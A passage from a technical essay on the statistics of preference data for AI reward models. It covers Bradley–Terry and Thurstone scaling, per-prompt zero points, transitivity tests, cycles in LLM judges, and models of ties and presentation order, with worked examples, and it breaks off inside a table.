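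One more judgment can overturn this. If raters compare B with D and prefer D, the estimates become finite, with A and D tied at 0.69 logits above B and C. The two pairs, which were infinitely far apart, now have the same average.

Statisticians can also rule out infinite scores in advance. Newman recommends assuming that an answer's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving every answer one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a score of zero. With the original five judgments, the scores become 0.41 for A, 0.21 for B, −0.21 for D and −0.41 for C. The estimated chance that B beats D drops from 100% to 60%, although with so few judgments the assumption largely determines these results.

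A few reward systems do fit the model this way. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, schedules several comparisons for each attempt at a task, covering 20 of the 28 possible pairs when there are eight attempts. A penalty on large scores keeps the estimates finite.

### How shared features rescue reward data

Ordinary preference datasets are much sparser. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with the Arena website, which has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. A typical reward dataset has N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once and either wins or loses its only comparison. Answers to different prompts are never compared. For such unlinked items, Butler and Whelan call the predicted probability that one beats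 the other "arbitrary", since any value fits the data equally well.

If each answer had its own free score, maximum likelihood would put an infinite gap between the two answers to every prompt and leave everything else undetermined. In 1973, the statistician A. Springall proposed a solution, which was to predict scale values from features of the items. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features.

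Suppose 100 prompts each have one comparison between an answer that explains its reasoning and one that doesn't, and the explained answer wins 75 times. Each individual answer has still either won or lost its only comparison. The feature, however, has 75 wins and 25 losses, so its weight is finite and equals the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 logits. The regression can then score an answer that no rater has seen. A neural reward model extends this idea by learning the features as well as the weights.

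Ford's problem can also arise with features. If explained answers had won all 100 comparisons, the weight would be infinite. A large network can usually fit some combination of features that ranks every training pair correctly, and widening the gaps between scores then keeps raising the likelihood. Developers limit this by stopping training early, often after one pass through the data, or by penalizing large scores. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

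Sun and colleagues proved that the approach can work in principle. They represent each prompt and answer by an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. If the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding and few comparisons are lopsided, the network's predicted probabilities and reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

The gap between two answers' scores is hardest to learn when one answer nearly always wins. An error of one percentage point in the estimated win probability changes the gap by about 0.04 logits when the true probability is 50%, but by about half a logit when it is 98%.

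The guarantee is of little use for datasets of realistic size. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers and a twice-differentiable reward, ten times as many comparisons would shrink the main term of the error bound by less than 1%, and another factor in the bound grows with the data. Reward models learn much faster than that, probably because the differences that matter to raters involve far fewer than 2,048 dimensions.

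### Each prompt has its own zero

Features that both answers share disappear from the regression. If both answers are about bread, "about bread" subtracts to zero, and the comparison provides no information about its weight. The same is true of anything that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to both bread scores leaves the gap at 0.8, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of same-prompt comparisons unchanged. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero. Sun and colleagues describe their estimate as correct up to an additive constant, but when all the comparisons are within prompts, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

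A trained network still assigns some level to each prompt. No comparison corrects that level, so it depends on how the network was initialized and how it generalizes.

Like the half-point error described earlier, the extra 5 makes no difference to best-of-n or GRPO. It also leaves the goal of PPO unchanged. With a penalty of strength λ for drifting from a reference model, Zhao derives the best possible policy as

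$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of answer $y$. Adding 5 multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount.

In practice, though, the offset adds noise to PPO until the value function learns it. For example, the good and bad answers to a bread prompt might score 0.4 and −0.4, while those to a tax prompt with an offset of 5 score 5.4 and 4.6. If the developer centers the advantages over the whole batch, as is common, then early in training the bread answers get advantages of −2.1 and −2.9 and the tax answers get 2.9 and 2.1. The update therefore makes the good bread answer less likely and the bad tax answer more likely.

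*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies for the weaknesses of Bradley–Terry models, including subtracting a running mean from the rewards. This removes an offset shared by all prompts, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, instead make the rewards for each prompt sum to zero. This removes the varying offset too, but it also removes any information about whether one prompt's answers are better than another's.

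Quality thresholds do need a common zero. A rule that shows users only answers scoring above 1 would let through every tax answer, however bad. The same problem arises when a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the top tenth for further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" and recommends a calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. But one conversion curve for all prompts can't fix the problem if a score of 3 is excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

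Each reward's zero point is arbitrary. This doesn't affect how a plain weighted sum of rewards ranks answers to the same prompt, but it can change the result when rewards are combined with a minimum, a product or a safety cut-off. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer B scores 1 and 1.5. B has the higher total, and adding 5 to both safety scores doesn't change that. If the developer instead uses the lower of each answer's two scores as its reward, B wins by 1 to 0 before the addition, but A wins by 2 to 1 after it.

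### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to find the best answer only has to rank the answers correctly, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter. The Bradley–Terry loss also trains the model to predict how likely one answer is to be preferred to another, which may be harder than necessary.

A simpler method is to split up the pairs, label each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, and train a classifier on the individual answers. The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical opponent rather than a particular one, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Any standard classifier will work, including decision-tree methods that train quickly on a laptop.

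They tested this in more than 12,000 runs, using three open language models with and without fine-tuning and two Anthropic datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a public reward model as the rater, treated its scores as the truth, and added random errors that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the public model scored the pick. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as errors increased. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

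Best-of-500 depends only on the order of the reward scores, so these runs could not show what happens when the gaps between scores matter. The gaps matter whenever a policy must choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a policy can adopt a cautious style, which always produces an answer that scores 1.2, or a bold style, which produces an answer that scores 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1. Training for the highest average reward favors the cautious style.

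If we replace the scores with Zermelo's strengths, which predict the same choices and rank the answers in the same order, the cautious style gets 3.32 every time. The bold style gets 7.39 or 1, an average of 4.19, so it is now the better policy.

Because of the drift penalty, the gaps between scores affect the best policy even when each answer's score is certain. Suppose a reference model writes three answers with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and their scores are 2, 1.2 and 0. With λ = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 21%, 76% and 3%. If the strengths serve as rewards instead, the first answer gets 88% and the second 12%. Changing λ can't generally undo this, because using the strengths also changes the ratio between the two gaps.

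Correct order is therefore enough for best-of-n but not for PPO or GRPO, which also depend on the gaps between rewards. Sun and colleagues tie their claim to settings such as sampling-based optimization, and they chose best-of-n partly because running PPO thousands of times would have taken too much compute. Even where gaps matter, the Bradley–Terry gaps may be wrong, because they measure how reliably raters prefer one answer, which may differ from how much better it is. A typo that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than a wrong drug dose that most raters miss.

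### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters could link the prompts by comparing an answer about bread with an answer about tax law and saying which one serves its user better. The Bradley–Terry model allows such comparisons, and they would give the scores for both prompts a common zero.

Sun and colleagues recommend such cross-prompt comparisons for another reason. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters frequently mislabel them. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because some prompts are also easier to answer well than others. In one of their examples, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If prompts differ from one another as much as answers to a single prompt do, raters label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

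In the simulations, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs picked better answers than models trained on 40,000 same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were the middle two of ten ranked by quality. In that case, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful model. The advantage mostly disappeared when the two answers were the best and worst of ten. Developers normally collect randomly chosen pairs, and the quality gaps in these were nearly as small as those between the middle two.

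Human raters may do worse at this task than the simulated ones. The simulation gives a rater the same random error for a given gap whether or not the prompts match. People judging two answers to one prompt can hold both to the same standard, and any misunderstanding of the question affects how they judge both, so their impressions are correlated, in Thurstone's terms. If the correlation is 0.5 within prompts and zero across them, the noise is 1.41 times as large in cross-prompt comparisons, which cancels the gain in the example and returns accuracy to 67.5%.

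The simulated rater also had an unfair advantage, because it compared answers to different prompts using scores from a public reward model. If that model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most are, its zero point was arbitrary for each prompt. The cross-prompt labels would then be consistent but might not reflect quality. They still improved the choice among answers to a single prompt, but they are weak evidence that the method recovers a meaningful zero point shared across prompts.

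Developers who only rank answers to the same prompt can ignore the zero, provided they center rewards within each prompt. Those who need thresholds or pool answers across prompts can set a zero with little effort by scoring several answers from a fixed older model and subtracting their average. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, four answers locate the zero to within about half a logit and sixteen to within a quarter. A threshold then specifies how much better an answer must be than the old model's average. To judge whether an answer is good enough, developers need labels of single answers, such as those from the three-band sorting by people, which would also reveal unequal spreads.

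Centering has a firm algebraic justification, but the case for cross-prompt comparisons so far rests on simulated raters. Before paying for cross-prompt data, a developer could have people judge 500 cross-prompt pairs and 500 within-prompt pairs twice each, for a total of 2,000 judgments, and check whether they repeat their own choices as often across prompts as within them.

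## Tests of whether judgments fit one scale (1940 to 1969)

Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model both assign each answer a position on a single scale. If a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of positions can fit all three choices. Either the rater made a mistake or the choices don't come from a single scale. Between 1940 and 1969, statisticians and psychologists developed tests to distinguish these two cases. The tests require several comparisons among the same answers, which most reward data don't include.

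### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, counted circular triads, meaning sets of three items whose choices run in a circle like the one above. If a rater judges every pair among n items and item i wins $s_i$ times, the number of circular triads is

$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

The first term counts all the triads. In a consistent triad exactly one item beats both of the others, so the sum counts the consistent triads. The coefficient of consistence is $1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$, the largest possible value of T, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd n and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even n. The coefficient equals 1 when the choices fit a ranking and 0 when they are as circular as possible.

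Suppose a rater's choices among five answers match the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. The answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, so the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and three of the ten triads are circular. At most five could be circular, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the exception had been B beating A, the choices would have fitted the ranking B, A, C, D, E perfectly, and the coefficient would have been 1.

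Five answers are too few for a useful test. Choosing by coin flip makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, or 2.5 out of ten, and one odd choice was enough to give this rater more than that. Coin flips also produce a perfect ranking 12% of the time with five answers, but only 2% with six. R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, the manual page for a program that runs the test, warns that the test's usual chi-square approximation may be wrong with fewer than eight items.

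A high coefficient doesn't make the judgments good, either. A rater who always picks the longer answer will score a perfect 1.

### Mosteller's test of fit

Counting triads uses only the direction of each choice. Mosteller's 1951 test also uses the win percentages. The researcher fits Case V, works out the percentage it predicts for each pair, and converts both the observed and the predicted proportions into angles, $\theta = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$. With n judgments per pair, the sampling variance of an angle in degrees is about 821/n, whatever the proportion. The test statistic is

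$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{(\theta_{\text{fitted}} - \theta_{\text{observed}})^2}{821/n}$$

For k items it has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is also its average value when the model is right.

Mosteller tried the test on the eight baseball teams of the 1948 American League, which played each other about 22 times. The test statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, a good fit. Other baseball data usually fitted too well, with less variation than chance would predict. Mosteller suspected that this came from mixing home and away games, because the win total of a team with a 75% chance in one kind of game and a 25% chance in the other varies less than that of a team with even odds in every game.

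A good fit can also mean that there were too few data to detect a misfit. Mosteller calculated that, for three nearly equal items with 48 judgments per pair, moving one pair's percentage 12.5 points away from the value consistent with the model would raise the chance of rejecting the model only from 5% to 16%.

Counting triads can be an even weaker test. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built two overlapping cycles into the preferences. The triad count detected the misfit 7.8% of the time, while a test based on squared differences between observed and fitted results detected it 81.8% of the time. Much of the improvement came from recording how strongly each comparison favored one item, since a triad count that used this information reached 49.6%. Singh and Davidov's test also rejected a single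 scale in each of the nine professional basketball seasons they analyzed.

### Three kinds of transitivity

Because choices vary, psychologists define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose raters prefer A to B 76% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 69%, the smaller of the two percentages, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 76%, the larger. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 87.6%, and its predictions always satisfy all three conditions.

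Real choices can violate the strong version when some items resemble each other. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. The listener chooses the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven recording and likes the two recordings equally. Luce's axiom assigns the three items strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so the listener should choose the Debussy only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, when all three are available. But adding the second Beethoven recording should mostly draw choices from the first, so the Debussy's share should stay near 60%.

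In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed that similarity also matters when people compare only two items. They asked people which of two geometric figures was larger, and found that people detected a given difference in size more reliably when the shapes were alike.

The same thing can happen with the earlier example of answer A and its edited copy B, where correlated impressions raise A's win rate to 76%. If an independently written answer C is as good as B, then B and C split evenly, but A beats C only 64% of the time. This breaks strong transitivity even though all three answers lie on one scale of quality. Mosteller's test would take roughly 160 judgments of each pair to have a 50% chance of detecting the misfit.

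Moderate transitivity is a better test of whether a single scale exists, because Thurstone's full law always satisfies it. The gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, while the standard deviation of the difference between impressions of A and C can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations for A–B and B–C. Dividing the A–C gap by its standard deviation therefore gives a normal deviate at least as large as the smaller of those for A–B and B–C. Correlated impressions and unequal spreads can explain a failure of strong transitivity, but not of moderate or weak transitivity.

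### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tried to produce violations of the weak version. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered students five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7/24, and each subsequent gamble paid 25 cents less but had a chance 1/24 higher, down to $4.00 with a chance of 11/24. Each chance was shown as a shaded sector of a circle, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected students to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles. A rater comparing AI answers could similarly pick the more thorough answer when two are close in length, but the shorter one when the lengths are very different.

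Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned toward the expected cycle. Each of the eight then judged all ten pairs 20 times. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize at least 75% of the time in every neighboring pair, but preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Tversky reported significant violations of weak transitivity for most of the eight. Because of the screening, that share can't be used as an estimate for people in general.

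The violations were also weaker than they looked. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found that only one of the eight students had violated weak transitivity significantly. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made the more basic objection that a person might have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it from time to time. In any ranking of A, B and C, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so their three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, however often the ranking changes.

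For the $5.00, $4.50 and $4.00 gambles, the same student's proportions were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, for a total of 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that total is about 0.17, so the excess over 2 could easily be chance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that many were consistent with transitive preferences.

This reanalysis supports the view that people judge consistently, but not that their judgments fit a single scale. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so it fits badly whether a rater has circular preferences or switches between several consistent rankings.

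### Ideal points and pooled raters

Thurstone's scale also assumes that more is better. Clyde Coombs, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed in 1950 that people instead prefer whatever is closest to their own ideal point. For example, one person wants two spoons of sugar in their tea and another wants none, though both agree on which cup is sweeter.

Suppose half the raters want answers of 150 words and half want 350, and they compare answers of 100, 250 and 400 words. The raters split evenly on every pair, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them. A reward network can learn a score that peaks at medium length, but it can't give one answer different scores for different raters.

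These raters disagree without producing a cycle. If everyone has one ideal point on the same dimension, majority preferences among an odd number of raters never form one. When raters weigh several qualities differently, however, a cycle becomes possible:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters can each be consistent even when two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that scores can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences are transitive.

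A dataset can contain a lot of disagreement and very few such cycles, because a cycle requires a fairly specific pattern of disagreement. If three raters each pick a ranking of three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle.

### What reward data can reveal

The usual preference dataset contains no triads because it compares each answer only once. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistic is always zero when the comparisons form no closed loop, because the fitted scores then reproduce every result exactly. Asking raters to rank four answers or turning one rater's ratings into pairs doesn't help, since neither can produce a cycle.

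Preferences between types of answer can form a loop even when preferences between individual answers don't. For example, raters might prefer detailed answers to brief ones, brief to cautious, and cautious to detailed. If each comparison came from different prompts, the loop might only mean that the best style depends on the question.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for any model in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores, which includes both Case V and Bradley–Terry. It splits the judgments of each pair in half, fits the scores on the first half and checks the predictions on the second. If the model predicts that A wins with probability F, and A actually wins Z of the k comparisons in the second half, the pair contributes

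$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} + F^2 - 2F\,\frac{Z}{k}$$

On average, this contribution equals the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. For example, suppose the model predicts that A wins with probability F = 0.6, and the pair is compared k = 2 times. The contribution is 0.16 if A wins both comparisons, −0.24 if it wins one and 0.36 if it wins neither. These values average to zero if the true probability is also 0.6, and to (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 if it is 0.9. The test adds up the contributions and rejects the model if the total exceeds 95% of the totals from data simulated from the model.

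When k is 1, the formula divides by zero, so the test drops any pair with only one or two judgments. This excludes most reward data, but not votes on whole chatbots. Makur and Singh repeatedly split votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard at random. For small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, but for 21 chatbots about 60% did. Makur and Singh suggest that a single scale works well for groups of about nine chatbots. Their data recorded which chatbot's response came first, so some of the misfit may be an order effect.

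### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Language models can judge the same items repeatedly, which makes them easier to test than people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the outputs of different models and found cycles in all four scenarios, generally more when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced more cycles. We would expect both patterns from noise, because a judge that can't tell two answers apart chooses almost at random.

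Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain violations of strong transitivity. Seven open models judged every pair within four sets of 50 items, which were jokes, characters in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, using four wordings and both presentation orders. In nearly every case, the violations were larger than one ordering with independent noise could explain, even with the wording and presentation order fixed.

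Strong transitivity can fail because of similarity alone, though, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. Some of their examples are harder to explain by similarity. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. If the reported percentages are accurate, these choices violate even weak transitivity.

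Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry scales, each with a share of the choices. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single scale did. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, it gave three orderings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest mostly favored saving children and pregnant women, while the second favored doctors and executives. But separate orderings don't always reflect separate values. City populations are a matter of fact, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of them also produced several orderings, with Denver third in two and 41st in the main one.

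Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small language models decide which people most needed housing or emergency care. The share of circular triads stayed about constant as the number of people grew, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores predicts a steep fall. This is not evidence against a single scale, however, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one set of judgments. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole set, whatever model produced the choices.

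None of these studies had people judge all three pairings of three AI answers to the same prompt, so they can't show how common cycles are in human reward data. Removing cycles without knowing their cause is risky. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes filtering inconsistent preferences out of the data used to train LLM judges. This should help when cycles come from noise, but it removes real disagreement when they come from pooling raters with different priorities.

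### Reward models without a single score

A model that scores pairs instead of single answers can represent a cycle. The General Preference Model gives each answer a list of coordinates and computes the log-odds of a preference from both lists. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If three answers are spaced 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

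This version can't also represent a fourth answer that beats all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an ordinary score to the circular part. A fourth answer with a score two logits higher than the others beats all three wherever it lies on the circle, because the circular part shifts the log-odds by at most 1.

The best combined model scored 57.6% with a two-billion-parameter network on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model usually has to pick the best of four answers. The best purely circular model scored 56.4% and the Bradley–Terry model 55.9%. With eight billion parameters, the combined model scored 71.0% and the Bradley–Terry model 70.1%. Minor design choices mattered almost as much. Removing the limit on the length of the coordinate lists raised one larger version from 70.7% to 71.3%. A benchmark that labels answers correct or incorrect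 doesn't require cycles, so the gains may have come from the model's extra flexibility.

A policy can't simply maximize a score when preferences are circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual alternative, looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three raters in the table, that policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time, while a policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

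Huang and colleagues trained policies in this way. With the smaller preference models, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, versus 40.9% for a standard version using Bradley–Terry preferences. The full method also changed the training algorithm, and GPT models judged the results, so modeling cycles accounts for only part of the gain, if any.

Before adopting such a model, developers should check whether their raters' judgments form cycles. They could take 200 prompts with three answers each and have three raters judge all three pairs twice, some days apart, which makes 3,600 judgments in all. They could use the repeats to estimate how many cycles each rater's own noise would produce. The same raters should judge all three pairs because judgments without rater identities can hide who disagrees with whom. For example, every pair splits evenly if half the raters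 rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

A single score can't represent a majority cycle, but there is little evidence that such cycles are common among human raters, or that modeling them produces answers people like better. If they are rare, a single score can at least rank the answers as most raters would.

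## Ties and presentation order (1967 to 1977)

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B, and doesn't account for which answer the rater reads first. But raters sometimes see no difference between two answers, and some favor an answer because it comes first or second. Between 1967 and 1977, statisticians extended the model to cover both cases. Most reward models still use the original 1952 version, so ties and order effects can distort the gaps between their scores.

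### Two models of a tie

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that ties happen when a difference is too small to notice. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes the idea as a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough. The rater picks A only if A seems better by more than a threshold η, picks B only if B seems better by more than η, and otherwise calls a tie. If the true gap between A and B is d logits, then

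$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-\eta)}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d+\eta}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that under the axiom, A's and B's chances of winning should have the same ratio as their strengths, and that Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it by adding a term for ties to the denominator:

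$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

The chance of a tie has the same denominator, with $\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}$ as the numerator. When every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a league table that awards two points for a win and one for a tie.

Suppose a third of equally good pairs end in a tie, which makes η = 0.69 and ν = 1. For the two bread answers, 0.8 logits apart, the models predict:

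| | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 53% | 47% |
| Tie | 29% | 32% |
| B wins | 18% | 21% |
| Estimated gap if the developer deletes ties | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Estimated gap if raters settle ties by coin flip | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The two models predict similar votes, but the choice of model changes how much the handling of ties affects the gap. Deleting ties leaves the gap unchanged under Davidson's model but widens it by almost a third under Rao and Kupper's. Breaking ties by coin flip shrinks the gap by about a tenth under Rao and Kupper's model and about a third under Davidson's.

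The size of the error depends on how common ties are. If equally matched items tie a fifth of the time, deleting ties stretches small gaps by 20% under Rao and Kupper's model. Breaking ties by coin flip shrinks these gaps by 4% under that model and by 20% under Davidson's.

### Are forced choices coin flips?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the effect of coin flips under Rao and Kupper's model. With θ = $e^\eta$, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the forced choices learns the gap

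$$\hat{d} = d + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The error always shrinks the gap, but never by more than $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.22 logits in the example. The ranking of the answers doesn't change. Under Liu and colleagues' own model, the error is modest unless ties are very common, although they consider it substantial.

The result also depends on their assumption that raters who see no difference choose at random. In Rao and Kupper's model, such a rater still has an impression of the difference, but it is below the threshold. If the rater goes by that impression when forced to choose, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the estimated gap equals the true gap of 0.8.

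In 1884, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare nearly equal pressures and report their confidence. The subjects chose correctly more often than chance even when they reported no confidence. Comparing two essays or chatbot answers may be different, because a rater might have several faint impressions, some favoring one text and some the other.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data offer a modern but inconclusive test. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters no way to call two answers equally good, to discourage fence-sitting. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed an overall preference for one answer, but random choices could also produce this result. Each pair had three to five raters, and the developers averaged the three most similar judgments. If every rater picked an answer at random and called it "slightly better", three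 raters would all agree a quarter of the time, and at least three of five always would.

### Training with ties and degrees of preference

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analyzed 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots and found that 20.4% of the votes were ties. They report that the two standard tie models missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Both models use a single tie parameter for all pairs, so they can't represent a pair that ties more often than other pairs with the same difference in quality. That might happen when two chatbots write nearly identical answers.

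Ameli and colleagues let the tie parameter vary between pairs, which they say cut the error on ties by two orders of magnitude. The improvement in predicting individual votes was much smaller. With 2,579 extra parameters, the average loss of Rao and Kupper's model fell from 1.0095 to 1.0050. Davidson's fell from 1.0100 to 1.0052, so the votes give little reason to prefer either model. The top chatbots kept stable ranks whichever model Ameli and colleagues used.

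The earlier Arena ranking counted each tie as half a win for each side. On average, this has the same effect as deciding ties by coin flip. Within a single pair, it preserves the ranking but shrinks the gap between the two models.

Reward modelers have also begun to train on ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* builds both tie models into DPO, so that training on a tied pair moves the two answers' implied rewards closer together. Labeling ties by coin flip would do this too, but only after many random updates in opposite directions had canceled out. Tie labels should therefore reduce the amount of data needed, even where they don't change the final reward gap.

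Liu and colleagues found that training with ties worked better than training without them, but language models supplied the tie labels because human datasets with ties are scarce. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a video reward model on expert judgments. The experts could, for example, call two clips comparable in color and lighting while preferring one for its camera work.

HelpSteer2's raters instead said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better. They had to choose, but the developers still removed ties by dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength of preference. One was Meta's method, which requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences. The other multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if stronger preferences had appeared two or three times in the data.

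The model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and Meta's method. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% with the multiplied loss, 92.7% with the ordinary loss and 93.0% with Meta's method. A gain of about one point on 2,985 tasks is encouraging but small.

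The multiplied loss also changes what the score means. Suppose raters judge the explained answer much better in six of ten similar pairs and the brief answer slightly better in the other four. Under the ordinary loss, explained answers score 0.41 logits higher than brief ones. Under the multiplied loss, they score 1.50 logits higher. The larger gap may be more useful as a reward, but it no longer predicts how often raters will choose the explained answer.

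### A parameter for order

In the 1850s, Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who founded the experimental study of sensation, noticed that which of two weights felt heavier depended partly on which one he lifted first. Psychologists later named this the time-order error. In many experiments, the second of two equal weights or sounds seemed heavier or louder when there was a pause of several seconds between them, but the effect could reverse when the pause was short.

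In 1977, Davidson and Robert Beaver gave order its own parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. It multiplies the strength of the second item, in the same way that a home advantage changes a team's odds. On the logit scale, a rater with a side preference of b toward the first answer chooses A with probability

$$P(A \mid A \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(A \mid A \text{ second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-b)}}$$

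A negative b means that the rater leans toward the second answer. Davidson and Beaver's model can also include Davidson's term for ties.

The usual remedy is to randomize the order, so that each answer benefits from the side preference equally often. This removes the favoritism, but it also shrinks the gap. If A is truly one logit better than B, the results are:

| Side preference (logits) | A wins when first | A wins when second | Apparent gap with random order | Same answer wins in both orders |
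|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 1.00 | 61% |
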